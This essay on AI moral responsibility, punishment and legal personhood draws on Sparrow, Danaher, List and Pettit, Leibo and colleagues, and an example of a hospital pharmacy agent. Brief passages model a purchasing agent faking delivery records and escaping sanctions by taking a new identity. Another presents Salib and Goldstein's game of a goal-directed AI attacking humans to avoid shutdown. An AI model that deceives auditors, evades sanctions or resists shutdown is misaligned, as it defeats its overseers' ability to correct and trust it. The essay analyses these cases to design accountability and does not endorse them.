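A more familiar problem with the claim that usefulness makes something responsible is that blaming an innocent person can be useful. Suppose that after the morphine overdose, the hospital's managers want staff to read every label. They know staff would be more careful for years if everyone believed a certain pharmacist had skipped the check. She was at home with flu that day, and has since moved abroad and will never hear about it. Blaming her might well do more good than harm, but she didn't skip the check. Tigard acknowledges a version of this worry in a note, writing that accounts of punishment based on consequences "might not properly distinguish wrongdoers from others".

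A defender of the Extension Argument can point out that the premise is about types of being. Treating adult human beings as responsible does good, so the pharmacist is the kind of being that can be responsible. We still have to find out who did what to decide whether she is responsible for this overdose. A practice that regularly blamed innocent people would also lose its good effects once people found out.

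This deals with the pharmacist, but the same problem arises for whole types. Suppose some towns put their rivers on trial after every flood. The trials calm people down and remind them to repair the banks, so these towns suffer less damage. As Bernáth states the premise, it would follow that rivers are morally responsible. A defender could avoid this result by counting only the benefits that arise because the accused understands that others hold it responsible and changes its conduct. Dennett and Hage both have such benefits in mind. Dennett wants people to realise that others will hold them responsible, and Hage imagines a program that considers its potential responsibility when it decides what to do. But then whether an agent is responsible depends partly on what it can understand and do, and not only on the benefits of holding it responsible.

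### Keeping the practice without the claim

Bernáth suggests that people who think unconscious machines could be responsible should give up the Extension Argument and start from Strawson instead. They could then say that if a community spontaneously came to blame machines, those machines would be responsible, whatever they were like inside. He sees two limits to this argument. It could only justify a change that had already happened, so philosophers couldn't use it to recommend one. And perhaps people can't really blame something without regarding it as conscious. In that case, the pharmacy staff who resent their agent already believe, without fully acknowledging it, that it is conscious, and if it isn't, their resentment rests on a false belief.

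A less drastic repair is to drop only the premise that usefulness makes a being responsible. If assigning duties to an unconscious agent, questioning it and sanctioning it had good results, we could still have good reason to do these things, but we couldn't conclude that the agent was morally responsible. This is functional accountability, and most of Bernáth's objections don't apply to it, because it doesn't require anyone to show that consciousness has no effects or to predict the future of morality. Bernáth says that proposals for weaker kinds of responsibility, such as Stahl's, need separate examination.

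Some of the benefits would be lost. Hage lists three purposes that holding agents liable might serve: influencing the agent, influencing other agents, and satisfying people who believe agents should bear the consequences of their actions. He thinks the third depends on a false belief about desert, and that it hardly applies to machines anyway, since few people think machines deserve anything. If the patient's family did want the agent to get what it deserved, the hospital could satisfy them only by letting them hold a belief it didn't share.

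Holding software responsible could plausibly serve the second purpose. Hage suggests that people might behave better if they thought they would certainly have to answer for what they do, since even software must. Whether it serves the first purpose depends on the program. A simple trading program would carry on as before, but a more sophisticated one might take a past sanction into account. In 2017 Hage knew of no working system that did this, though he thought one could probably already be built. A pharmacy agent based on a language model could at least read the committee's ruling before placing its next order, and the hospital could check whether the ruling changed the agent's behavior.

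Hage also allows that making programmers or users liable might work better. The agent was held accountable because doing so was supposed to produce good results. If the hospital found that charging the vendor for every wrong order prevented more mistakes than suspending the agent, that would be a reason to charge the vendor instead.

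## Can something that feels nothing be blamed or punished?

A hospital that suspends its ordering agent after a harmful mistake has sanctioned it, but many people would hesitate to call this punishment, because punishment is supposed to hurt and the agent feels nothing. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow builds on this hesitation to argue that no machine in the foreseeable future can be morally responsible for what it does.

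### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have made clear that they want to surrender. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so he asks whether we could charge the aircraft. He argues that to hold someone morally responsible is to regard them as a fitting target of blame or praise, and therefore of punishment or reward. Nothing can be a fitting target of punishment unless we can at least imagine punishing it. He assumes that punishment must make its target suffer, because he thinks the most plausible theories of punishment require this. But it is hard to imagine a machine suffering, whatever we do to it. He concludes that we can't punish the aircraft, and so it isn't morally responsible.

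Sparrow allows that an advanced machine might have goals of its own. If it earned wages, the army could dock them. The army could also lock the machine up, send shocks through its damage sensors or destroy it. Sparrow thinks these measures might satisfy our wish for revenge without being punishment. If a grieving relative asked whether the machine had suffered enough, saying that its gears were grinding for lack of oil would not answer the question. To count as punishment, the machine's suffering must be such that we would feel we had seriously wronged it and owed it recompense if it turned out to be innocent. But then the machine would be a moral person, and sending it to war in place of a soldier would no longer spare anyone. Véliz reaches a similar conclusion. She says that punishing robots "would be mere staging", since being locked in a cell is a punishment only for someone who values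 freedom.

The argument assumes that anything we can blame can also be punished. The dead seem to be a counterexample, since we blame them although nobody can punish them. Bernáth, who defends the argument, answers that someone could have punished them while they were alive, whereas nobody could ever have punished a machine that feels nothing. He also connects blame to punishment by treating blame as a mild punishment that works through guilt and shame.

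The claim that punishment requires suffering is also open to doubt. A rich driver may pay a speeding fine without noticing that the money has left her account, yet the court still seems to have punished her, because it took something she had an interest in keeping. If such a loss is enough, then whether something that feels nothing can be punished depends on whether it can have interests. People who think it can have goals may disagree with Véliz about that.

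Sparrow also doesn't think that being able to suffer is enough to make someone a fitting target of punishment. Child soldiers can suffer, but he denies that they are fitting targets, because they don't fully understand the moral side of what they do and so can't connect the punishment with the crime. A very capable machine might instead be able to explain exactly why it was punished but be unable to mind the punishment.

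Bernáth imagines a woman in roughly this position. You blame her for something she did. She says she knows you blame her, that you have good reason to be angry and that she will act better in future, but she feels no guilt or shame. Bernáth thinks you would wonder whether blaming her had any point, since explaining why the act was unacceptable would apparently have worked just as well. If the act was evil, though, you would stay angry and want her to feel worse. He concludes that the aim of blame is to cause painful moral emotions, and that anyone who denies this needs a strong argument.

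The first of these reactions suggests that after an ordinary wrong we mostly want the other person to understand and change, which this woman has offered to do. Only the second requires pain. We might also distrust her because we expect people who feel no guilt to break such promises. With software, we could check the promise by giving the system the same choice a thousand times. If the woman kept her promise for ten years, some victims would be satisfied. Others would still want the act to have troubled her, and whether blame requires this depends on what blame is for.

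### What blame is for

*A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* (Gogoshin, 2024) surveys philosophers' views on what blame is for. The simplest, which Dennett accepts, is that blame deters. He adds that people who stay in good standing have access to the benefits of cooperation. For blame to deter, its target only has to anticipate penalties and adjust its behaviour.

Wallace and others have objected that such theories reduce blame to a system of reward and punishment. Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer argue instead that blame makes people more sensitive to moral reasons, because recognising those reasons is a social skill that people develop and maintain through one another's reactions. When a father shouts at his son for pulling the cat's tail, he wants the boy to learn that it hurts the cat, not just how to avoid being shouted at.

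A person usually learns such lessons partly by feeling bad, but The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that a machine could learn them without feeling anything. The essay proposes "machine guilt", a state in which a system represents that it did wrong and how seriously, and therefore revises its assessment of similar actions. If criticism of the morphine order also made the pharmacy agent more careful with insulin, whether or not anyone was auditing it, the criticism would achieve much of what Vargas and McGeer want from blame without causing any pain.

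The essay then claims that a robot with machine guilt would deserve blame. It argues that someone deserves blame when it is appropriate to direct the functions of blame at them. One function is to judge an act wrong, and another is to get the wrongdoer to acknowledge this. A robot that could act wrongly, and could report that it was revising its assessments, would be a suitable target for both. But the essay supposes that these robots would lack full moral agency and have moral abilities only in the area they were trained for. It isn't clear that such a robot could acknowledge a wrong rather than just register an error.

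Many philosophers also use "desert" in a stronger sense. Gogoshin uses Derk Pereboom's definition of basic desert, on which a person deserves blame just because she did the act while understanding its moral status, not because blaming her would achieve anything. Gogoshin assumes that AI systems can't deserve blame in this sense. Even if blaming them served every practical function of blame, that wouldn't show that they deserved it.

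Other philosophers, like Watson, think blame communicates a demand for regard, which the wrongdoer is supposed to take in. For Miranda Fricker, taking it in means feeling remorse, which she defines as "a pained moral perception of the wrong one has done", and an agent without feelings can't do that. But if it means understanding the demand, admitting that it is justified and acting on it, then Bernáth's wrongdoer has taken it in, and a system with the abilities Semler describes could too. Fricker also thinks blame should bring the wrongdoer's understanding of the act into line with the victim's. The pharmacy agent will never know what it was like for the patient to stop breathing, but most people who might be to blame for the overdose don't know that either.

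Pamela Hieronymi, Angela Smith and Matthew Talbert think of blame as protest. Wrongful conduct can imply that the victim doesn't matter, and people who blame the wrongdoer challenge that claim. Smith adds that they may be looking for acknowledgement from the moral community as well as from the wrongdoer. The patient's family could insist in public that safety matters more than a delivery date, and other people could agree, however the agent responded. So protest can achieve some of its aims even if its target feels nothing and doesn't respond. But the conduct must imply a claim that people can challenge. If the order expressed no judgment about patients, the family should protest against the hospital and the vendor for letting software rank products that way.

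T. M. Scanlon connects blame with relationships. If your partner lies to you, the lie damages your relationship, and you blame your partner by changing your attitudes and expectations to reflect the damage. Pharmacy staff could stop relying on an agent that ordered carelessly, but that alone wouldn't be blame, since they would also stop relying on a lift that stuck between floors. To blame the agent in Scanlon's sense, they would need a relationship with it that it could damage. If that relationship has to be a friendship, the agent probably has to be able to feel. A working relationship in which each side makes and keeps commitments might not require feeling, if an artificial system can make commitments at all.

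Blame can also help people work out what they owe one another. McGeer thinks people discover and negotiate new expectations through such exchanges when circumstances change. An angry argument about the morphine order might lead the hospital's staff to agree on the rule about changes of strength, even if the agent took no part in it.

Retribution, the last purpose, means giving wrongdoers what they deserve for a moral wrong. Sparrow's claim that punishment requires suffering is most plausible here, because it is hard to see how anyone could exact retribution on a wrongdoer that was indifferent to everything that happened to it.

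### Sanctions and deterrence

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) give four purposes for sanctioning AI agents: deterrence, satisfying people's need for justice after a harm, removing faulty agents, and reform. They treat personhood as a set of rights and duties that communities assign to solve practical problems, so they don't make sanctions depend on consciousness. *Punishing Robots*, a reply to Sparrow, gives almost the same list and argues that only retribution requires a target that can suffer.

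Removal requires the least of its target, because an operator can switch off a machine that understands nothing. Reform requires a system that changes when people correct it. *Punishing Robots* concedes that engineers may be unable to repair some opaque systems, which they would then have to withdraw permanently. But the essay in The Gradient points out that engineers could design a robot to revise its behaviour as soon as someone told it that it had done wrong. Reforming that robot would require no further sanction, just as Bernáth thinks it might be enough to explain things to his wrongdoer.

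*Punishing Robots* suggests deterring a machine by threatening its goals. An officer might order a robot to clear a house of armed fighters without killing any civilians. A robot that understood this order and had no other aim wouldn't need a further threat, because killing a civilian would mean failing. A second order might allow up to three civilian deaths. The robot would still tend to avoid them, since each one would limit what it could do later. A third order might say that if any civilian died, there would be a 90 per cent chance of a reviewer declaring the mission a failure. Killing a civilian would then leave at most a 10 per cent chance of success, so the robot would do it only if its chance of succeeding without killing one had fallen below 10 per cent.

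*Punishing Robots* acknowledges a flaw in the second order. Suppose the house has four rooms with three civilians in each, and the robot has cleared three rooms without killing any of them. It can now throw grenades into the last room and stay within its limit. The third order has a similar flaw, since the robot loses nothing more by causing a second death after the first. In both cases the threat stops working once another death would no longer affect the mission, although the remaining civilians matter as much as the others.

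Deterrence requires the expected penalty to exceed the gain from cheating, as a simpler example shows. Suppose a purchasing agent pays for its own computing from an account it controls, and could gain $400 by faking a delivery record. The penalty is $5,000 and auditors detect 10 per cent of fakes, so the expected loss is 0.10 × $5,000 = $500. This is more than the agent would gain, so if it compares expected gains with expected losses, it will keep honest records. Now suppose it can escape four penalties in five by abandoning its identity and starting again under a new one. The expected loss falls to 0.10 × 0.20 × $5,000 = $100, and the penalty no longer deters the agent because faking the record leaves it $300 better off on average.

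These calculations don't involve pain, but they assume that the agent has foresight. It has to know about the penalty and estimate the odds of being caught. If it thinks that auditors detect only 5 per cent of fakes, it will expect to lose $250 and fake the record. It also needs enough to lose. If it has only $3,000, its expected loss at the original rate of detection is $300, and raising the fine won't increase that.

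Finally, the agent needs a lasting identity. Leibo and colleagues point out that people can't easily change their bodies and social ties to escape a sanction, whereas a program may be able to copy itself and get new credentials. They compare this to a "phoenix company", which people set up to avoid an old company's liabilities. In the example, the fine would have to be more than $20,000 to make up for the escapes, and the agent would need to have that much to lose. It might be easier to require agents to register under an identity they can't discard.

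Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that the law can't deter an AI system that has nothing to lose. They consider future systems that are at least as capable as humans and have goals people don't want them to have. Under current law such a system is property, and its owner will usually want to shut it down or reprogram it. Salib and Goldstein model the conflict as a game in which humans and the AI can each either attack, by trying to disable the other side permanently, or ignore the other side. Each gets 3,000 points if both ignore each other and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. So whatever the other does, each side does better by attacking, even though both would be better off if neither did.

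Threatening the AI with fines or prison doesn't change this, because it already expects people to shut it down if they can. Salib and Goldstein cite the economist George Stigler's similar point that someone already facing the death penalty can't be deterred from further crimes by the threat of something worse. They propose giving such systems the right to own property, make contracts and sue. An AI with profitable contracts would then have something to lose, and courts could penalize it in proportion to the violation or ban it from some kinds of business, as when a crooked lawyer loses his licence. The model depends on the AI pursuing goals, but not on whether it has experiences or moral worth.

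An AI may have something to lose besides property. The pharmacy agent owns nothing, but if it aims to keep the shelves full, losing its authority to order would set back that aim. The threat of losing it could influence the agent as long as the agent expected to keep its authority by behaving well. Salib and Goldstein also discuss a risk of letting AIs own property. Before a court takes an AI's wealth, the AI can use it to become more powerful, perhaps so powerful that no penalty would deter it. They would therefore base some penalties on how much a violation helped an AI gain such power, even if the violation had not yet harmed anyone.

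Penalties like these can be out of proportion to the harm done. This may make sense for deterrence, but retributivists think punishment should be in proportion to the wrong. In the delivery example, if the agent can't escape under a new name, a fine of just over $4,000 is enough to deter it when auditors detect 10 per cent of fakes, but the fine has to be over $20,000 when they detect 2 per cent. The agent has done the same thing in both cases, and it can't deserve five times the penalty just because the auditors detect fewer fakes.

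In this calculation, a penalty is also no different from a price. An agent that could gain $600 by faking the record would do so and accept the expected loss of $500, just as it might pay a $500 fee for a lawful service worth $600. Blaming someone means saying that she shouldn't have done it, even if she was willing to pay. Deterrence, by contrast, can work on an agent that has no idea it did anything wrong.

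### The wish for retribution

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, John Danaher (2016) expects robots to frustrate people's need for justice. When a robot injures someone, he predicts, people will look for a culprit who deserves punishment. The robot won't qualify, because it lacks the necessary moral capacities. Its makers often won't either, because they didn't intend the harm and weren't reckless or grossly negligent. This creates a retribution gap, in which people want to punish someone but nobody deserves it. Danaher distinguishes this from a gap in compensation, which is easier to close. A legislature could make manufacturers strictly liable for injuries, or set up a fund to pay victims, without finding anyone culpable.

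Danaher offers several kinds of evidence that people want retribution. People tend to see agency even where there is none, and they will punish those who break a group's norms even when they lose something by doing so. Brain studies suggest that they may enjoy punishing. Experiments by Kevin Carlsmith and John Darley suggest that people base punishment on how wrong the act was and how blameworthy the offender was, rather than on how well the punishment will deter.

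A consistent retributivist might reply that if nobody is culpable, nobody has escaped a deserved punishment, so no injustice has occurred. But the victims may still want to punish someone. Danaher warns that they may turn on a scapegoat, such as a programmer who did nothing wrong, or lose trust in the law.

Perhaps punishing the robot would satisfy the bereaved relatives. The essay in The Gradient describes an experiment by Kahn and colleagues (2012) in which people had to find seven items to win a game judged by a robot called Robovie. The task was easy enough for everyone to succeed, but Robovie, which the experimenters secretly controlled, insisted that each player had found only five. Afterwards, 65 per cent of the players held Robovie at least partly accountable, whereas nobody held a vending machine accountable at all. The essay cites this as evidence that punishing robots could satisfy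 people. But being cheated in a game is very different from losing a relative, and someone can hold a robot accountable without wanting to hurt it.

*People May Punish, But Not Blame Robots* (Lee, Ruijten and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people would blame or punish a robot that admitted wrongdoing, and compared an emotional robot with a non-emotional one. In two online studies that used videos, people were sometimes willing to punish a robot, more because it seemed to lack emotions than because it seemed to be an agent. In a laboratory study, participants were unwilling to blame or punish the robot. So even if a public sanction satisfied people who had only seen a robot on a screen, it might not satisfy those who had dealt with one in person.

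Gogoshin thinks people should resist the wish for retribution and denies that punishing wrongdoers is good in itself, but accepts that someone who does grave and malicious harm can't simply be allowed to get away with it. There are other ways to pursue justice, some without punishment, and Gogoshin cites Königs's suggestion that sanctions aimed at the future could also satisfy the public. The essay in The Gradient says more bluntly that if a sanction on a robot leaves us unsatisfied only because it doesn't hurt, "so much the worse for such desires".

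*Punishing Robots* adds that countries often give up retribution for the sake of peace, as the Allies did when they granted Emperor Hirohito immunity after the Second World War. This shows that other things can matter more than retribution, but someone could accept the bargain and still regret that Hirohito went unpunished. Even a good argument against wanting retribution may not make the desire go away. Still, the patient's family may want things that the hospital can provide, such as a true account of what happened, a sincere apology from the people in charge and proof that the ordering system is now safer. But nobody can make the agent suffer, even if the family also wants that.

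Gogoshin questions the value of blame between people as well, and denies that AI created the problem of responsibility gaps. If Gogoshin is right that nobody should have to suffer merely as payback, then a machine's inability to suffer in this way is no reason to exclude it from moral responsibility. Someone who accepts this but still wants to exclude the machine needs to show that feeling is essential to some other part of blame, perhaps by defending Fricker's view that a wrongdoer who takes blame seriously must find it painful.

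## What do ships and corporations show about responsibility without a mind?

For several centuries, if a cart ran over and killed someone in England, its owner had to give up the cart or pay its value to the Crown, even if the owner had done nothing wrong. Lawyers called the cart a deodand, from the Latin for "to be given to God", because the Crown had a duty to spend the proceeds on charity. According to the 18th-century jurist William Blackstone, if a man climbed the wheel of a stationary cart and fell to his death, the owner forfeited only the wheel. If the cart had been moving, the owner forfeited the whole cart and its load, because their weight had made the injury worse.

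Juries usually set a low value on the object until railways began to kill people in larger numbers. After an accident at Sonning killed nine passengers in 1841, a jury set the deodand at £1,000. Parliament abolished deodands in 1846 and, in the same year, gave bereaved families the right to sue whoever had wrongfully caused a death. Deodands show that courts can attach a consequence to an object merely because it caused harm. But the rule imposed only liability, which fell on the owner, and nobody gave the cart a duty, asked it for an account or expected it to do better. Such a rule would be of little use to the patient in the morphine case, because the money went to the Crown.

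### Ships under arrest

Someone with a claim arising from a ship's voyage can often sue the ship itself, in what is called an action in rem (against a thing). Officials arrest the ship, and if the owners don't come to court and settle the claim, the court can sell the ship or its cargo to pay it. Leibo and colleagues say the practice exists because it is convenient. A ship can do enormous damage while its owner lives abroad or hides behind shell companies, but officials can still arrest the ship.

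In *The Common Law* (1881), Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a justice of the US Supreme Court, imagined a collision that was entirely one ship's fault. The ship's owner had leased it to someone who put his own captain in charge, so the owner had no control over it and wasn't personally liable. Yet the injured party could have the ship sold. Holmes thought the rule made sense if people regarded the ship as the wrongdoer, and he called a ship "the most living of inanimate things". But he thought the rule had survived because the ship was often the only security for a claim against foreigners.

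American courts still speak of the vessel as the defendant. In England, the House of Lords decided in the Indian Grace case in 1997 that an action in rem, which is formally brought against the ship, is really an action against its owners. Officials in both countries still arrest ships, so the practice doesn't depend on treating the ship as a party to the case, much less on thinking that it did wrong.

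### A slave's fund and a river's guardians

A Roman slave owner could set aside a fund, the peculium, for a slave to trade with. If the slave ran up debts, creditors could sue the owner, but usually only up to the value of the fund. Leibo and colleagues suggest a "digital peculium" for AI agents, which would be registered capital or insurance to cover the damage they might do.

The Roman cap had exceptions. An owner who put a slave in charge of a shop was liable for all of the shop's debts, since customers had dealt with the slave as the owner's manager. The hospital put its agent in charge of ordering drugs, so a faithful copy of the Roman rules might not cap the hospital's liability to wholesalers. Slavery also shows that legal status need not match moral capacities. Slaves could act for moral reasons and could be wronged, but Roman law classed them as property. Lawmakers can deny personhood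 to people who have every capacity that responsibility requires, so a decision to grant it to a machine isn't evidence that the machine has those capacities.

The Whanganui River in New Zealand became a legal person in 2017, after local Māori had struggled for more than a century to have their relationship with it recognised. Parliament recognised the river as Te Awa Tupua, a living and indivisible whole, which local Māori regard as an ancestor, but it didn't claim that the river was conscious. The river formally has duties and liabilities as well as rights, but two human guardians act in its name, and nobody expects the river itself to explain events such as floods. The arrangement was meant to protect the river and to settle how two legal traditions would govern it.

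These precedents show that a legal system can treat something without a mind as a defendant, a fund or a holder of rights. The hospital's committee asks its agent for reasons, which no one does in these precedents. Corporations are a better comparison because they can have duties, answer questions about their conduct and change their policies when others object.

### Judgements that no member holds

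*The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) traces the idea of a corporate person to Pope Innocent IV, who wrote around 1250 that a monastery could hold certain rights as a *persona ficta*, or fictional person. Since it had no soul, its rights differed in kind from a human being's. Innocent also forbade excommunicating whole corporate bodies, because blameless members might suffer along with the guilty. On this view, a corporation is a convenient way of talking about its members. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some groups are more than that and can themselves be responsible.

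Their argument starts from a puzzle about voting. In an example from Pettit's *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007), the employees who own a company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a device that protects against electric shocks. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the device would work and the loss of pay would be bearable. Three of them vote as follows.

| | Is the danger serious? | Would the device work? | Is the loss bearable? | Give up the pay rise? |
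|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's views are inconsistent even though each employee's own views are consistent. Each condition for buying the device has majority support, but every employee rejects buying it. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that changing the voting rule can't fully solve this problem. When questions are connected in this way, no procedure can accept every consistent combination of individual views, give each member equal weight, treat every question alike, and always produce complete and consistent judgements for the group.

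A company that contradicted itself would find it hard to keep contracts or carry out plans. It can avoid this by voting only on the three conditions and accepting whatever follows from the results. The company then judges that it should buy the device, although no employee thinks so. List and Pettit conclude that we can't always infer a group's judgement from its members' judgements on the same question, and in that sense the group has a mind of its own.

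List and Pettit hold that an agent is fit to be held responsible if it faces a choice that matters morally, can understand and judge the options, and controls which one it takes. They think a well-organised company can meet all three conditions. Control seems the hardest to meet, because an employee always carries out the act. They compare this to a sealed flask that cracks when the water in it boils. A particular molecule cracks the glass, but the boiling ensured that some molecule would. Similarly, a company can control what happens by arranging for another employee to carry out a decision if the first one doesn't. They think the employee who acts can still be responsible for playing that part.

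In 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and sank, killing 193 people. An official inquiry found the ferry company "infected with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom. Prosecutors charged the company with manslaughter, but the judge stopped the trial because English law then required them to identify a senior individual who was guilty of the crime, and they couldn't. If companies can't be responsible themselves, there may be nobody to bear the full blame for a disaster like this. Parliament changed the law in 2007, so a court can now convict a company for the way its senior managers organise its work.

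None of List and Pettit's conditions mentions experience, and List has argued that groups probably don't have any. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), he compares companies with AI systems because both can be agents without being human. The pharmacy agent faces choices that matter morally and has some control over its orders, but it is less certain whether it can understand and judge those choices. Pettit also suggests that we may hold a group responsible before it is entirely fit for this, as parents do with children, hoping it will develop the abilities it lacks. This can work with companies because the people inside them can set up a safety committee, but a fixed program has nobody inside it to do so.

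### Conscious members

One objection to using companies as an example is that they are made up of conscious people, whereas software has no members. Semler notes that someone who thinks moral agency requires consciousness can still accept that companies are moral agents by saying that their members' consciousness makes this possible. She therefore doesn't rest her case on companies, and argues directly that something could be a moral agent without containing any consciousness.

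The voting example both weakens and supports the objection. Nobody in the company has the experience of concluding that it should buy the device, so a company can apparently reach a judgement that no conscious person has reached. But two conscious people reached each of the judgements from which it follows. B and C have both thought about the danger of electric shocks, and perhaps they could do so properly only because they know what it is like to be hurt.

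We could test this by replacing the employees one at a time with programs that cast the same votes for the same reasons. After the last replacement, the company would have the same policies, sign the same contracts and correct the same mistakes. If it stopped being responsible at some point, a critic would have to say what it had lost. Véliz could answer that its voters no longer valued anything, while Semler could reply that they still had everything responsibility requires. They would disagree about the programs just as they disagree about individual agents, so corporate responsibility can't settle the question. But if List and Pettit are right, companies do show that the party we blame doesn't need to have experiences of its own.

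### Corporate guilt

Some philosophers deny even this. They argue that a moral agent must be capable of guilt, and that guilt is a feeling, which a company can't have. In *Corporate Crocodile Tears?* (2017), Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess accept, at least for the sake of argument, that moral agents need reactive attitudes such as guilt and indignation. But they argue that a company can have states that function the same way as these attitudes, and that this is enough for moral agency.

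A person who feels guilty recognises that they have done wrong and cares about it. Guilt draws their attention back to the wrong and disposes them to admit it, make amends and act differently. A company whose chemicals have poisoned a stream could have a state with similar effects. It might come to accept that it had put profit ahead of its neighbours' safety. This would shape its decisions for years, leading it to pay for the clean-up before a court ordered it to and to turn down profitable work that carried the same risk. An apology published only on its lawyers' advice would be insincere. We can tell the difference, at least in principle, by looking at what the company does when acting on remorse is expensive and nobody is watching.

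The company's guilt may depend on the guilt of its staff. Perhaps it keeps reconsidering the poisoning of the stream because an engineer can't sleep and keeps raising the matter with the board, in which case human feeling would still be driving the process. But rules could partly replace the engineer. The company might require every decision about chemicals to be reviewed in light of the accident, and that requirement would remain in force after everyone who felt bad had retired. Nobody would have to feel pain for the rule to work, but a follower of Björnsson and Hess could reply that pain matters to guilt mainly because it makes a wrong hard to ignore.

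Fricker defines remorse as a pained perception of the wrong, and so would say that a company with only rules and records in place of guilt lacks something essential. If that view is wrong and rules and records can play the role of guilt in a company, it is hard to see why they couldn't in a program, unless the people who carry out the company's rules supply an understanding that the program lacks.

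### Personhood in pieces

Leibo and colleagues think we can avoid this dispute. They describe personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a community gives to something to solve a practical problem, and argue that these rights and duties can be assigned separately. They got the idea from work on property by Edella Schlager and Elinor Ostrom, who showed that land ownership also consists of separable rights. For example, someone may have the right to use a field but not to sell it. Similarly, an AI system could be able to sign contracts and bear sanctions without being able to vote.

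Leibo and colleagues' main example is an agent that earns enough money to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. Years later it does some harm, and there is no one to sue. The agent might have a legitimate use, such as settling a certain kind of dispute, and people who trust it might keep using it without knowing or caring who owned it. Leibo and colleagues propose treating it as maritime courts treat a ship. A court could seize its money or "arrest" its software.

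They sketch a legal form for such agents, the Chartered Autonomous Entity. It would have the right to continue existing, own property and make contracts. In return, it would have to keep to its mandate, be transparent, avoid harming the wider system and maintain itself. A temporary version would not have the right to continue existing and would have to delete itself under specified conditions.

Selling a ship raises money because the ship is unique and other people want it, but an agent's software may be easy to copy and worth little at auction. Leibo and colleagues therefore suggest that agents should need a registration certificate to do business, which courts could seize. They describe two ways of running a register. In one, the registrar records who operates the agent, checks its code and perhaps takes a deposit, and a court that finds the agent at fault sanctions only that agent. In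 the other, an agent can register only as part of a network of supervisors and colleagues, who may face milder sanctions if they failed to restrain it.

Copies cause trouble for both. To stop a sanctioned agent from starting again under a new name, the register could record which agent created which, and new agents could inherit their creator's reputation or begin on probation. But copies also cause trouble when they weren't made to evade a sanction. If the vendor runs the same pharmacy agent in 20 hospitals and one hospital suspends it, the other 19 copies will still put early delivery before a matching strength, because they all share the same fault.

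Copies also make it easy to avoid paying damages. Claudio Zucca points out in an abstract on Legal Theory Blog (*Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026) that AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can divide a business among many of them with little capital in each. Suppose the law requires each entity to hold $100,000, and a vendor puts $2 million into a single entity that serves all 20 hospitals. A patient who wins $1.5 million in damages can collect the full amount. If the vendor instead creates one entity per hospital and divides the money equally, every entity meets the requirement, but the patient can collect only $100,000. Shipowners have long divided their assets in a similar way. Many countries let a claimant arrest another ship belonging to the same owner, so owners put each ship in its own company.

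Zucca adds that entities running on the same model can all fail at once. If the same defect injured one patient in each hospital, the claims would come to $30 million, and even the undivided fund would cover only a fifteenth of that. A strict capital rule might not help either. Insurance regulators may require enough capital to survive all but the worst 0.5 per cent of years. A shared failure with a 1 in 300 chance each year could fall within that 0.5 per cent, so a company could satisfy the rule without setting aside anything for such a failure, and would gain little by preventing it. Zucca proposes adding up liability across all the entities under common control and making the model's developer liable for harm caused by the model's defects. That would move much of the burden back to a company run by people.

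### Whether consciousness makes a practical difference

Leibo and colleagues argue that an agent's consciousness is irrelevant to whether we should hold it accountable. They imagine a woman who trains an AI system on her diaries and messages and names it executor of her estate in her will. Her heirs need to know whether it is faithful to her values, consistent, competent with money and hard to manipulate. Whether it can suffer or consciously form an intention makes no difference to how well it does the job.

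They also accuse their opponents of using consciousness inconsistently. On this account, opponents treat the mere possibility of consciousness as enough to open a debate about whether AI systems might deserve rights, but demand impossible proof of the right inner states before accepting that AI systems can have responsibilities. This difference in standards may be reasonable. Protecting a being that feels nothing wastes some effort, while ignoring one that suffers may seriously wrong it. Mistakes about responsibility cause other harms, such as letting a guilty person off, so there is no reason to expect the same standard of proof for both questions.

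The executor example conflates intention with consciousness, which this debate needs to keep apart. Suppose money disappears from the estate. The heirs will want to know whether the executor misread an account or intentionally diverted the money and hid it, because the two call for different remedies. If Semler is right that intentions don't require experience, the heirs could establish what the executor intended without asking whether it was conscious. Consciousness would matter later, when they chose a sanction, because shutting a program away for ten years is a different act if the program can experience it.

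A more basic reply is that usefulness in law doesn't settle moral responsibility. The owner of the Ticonderoga loses the ship even though no one thinks the owner or the ship behaved badly. Leibo and colleagues would resist this contrast because they regard both moral and legal personhood as statuses that communities confer. They see the search for a deeper fact about who is a person as a distraction from designing better institutions. Yet people have practical reasons to distinguish a ship that must be sold from a captain who was drunk, since they would trust the ship once the captain was replaced but would still distrust the captain on another ship. A pragmatist can accept this distinction as useful, and should then accept that a good reason for making an agent liable isn't automatically a good reason for blaming it.

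### A human sponsor instead

Leibo and colleagues argue that a law requiring every AI agent to have a human or corporate sponsor would not be enough to make sure that somebody pays. A sponsor may die or hide behind anonymous companies. Even a sponsor who comes to court may escape liability by arguing that nobody could have foreseen or controlled what the agent did. Leibo and colleagues compare the ownerless agent to an escaped slave, whom courts sometimes treated as a quasi-person to assign responsibility for what the slave did.

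Strict liability would hold sponsors responsible even if they plead ignorance. A missing sponsor is harder to handle, but the proposed register has the same difficulty. It works only if banks, hosting companies and other agents refuse to deal with anything unregistered. If they can be made to do that, they can also refuse to deal with an agent whose sponsor has died and not been replaced. Otherwise, an agent that escapes the sponsorship rule will escape the register too.

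The case for personhood is strongest for an agent that so many people depend on that cutting it off would do more harm than letting it run. Even then, a court could appoint someone to take charge of it, as courts do with insolvent companies, and pay claims out of its funds in the meantime. This resembles what Leibo and colleagues call guardianship, which they accept can work as long as there is a guardian. Hoel and Aguirre go further. They want all AI systems to be registered and controlled by natural persons, with decisions that can be read in court, so that nobody can use the systems to escape liability.

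### Electronic persons and the law in 2026

In a resolution passed by 396 votes to 123 in February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a special legal status for robots in the long run. The most sophisticated autonomous robots could become "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused. The Parliament also suggested compulsory insurance and a compensation fund.

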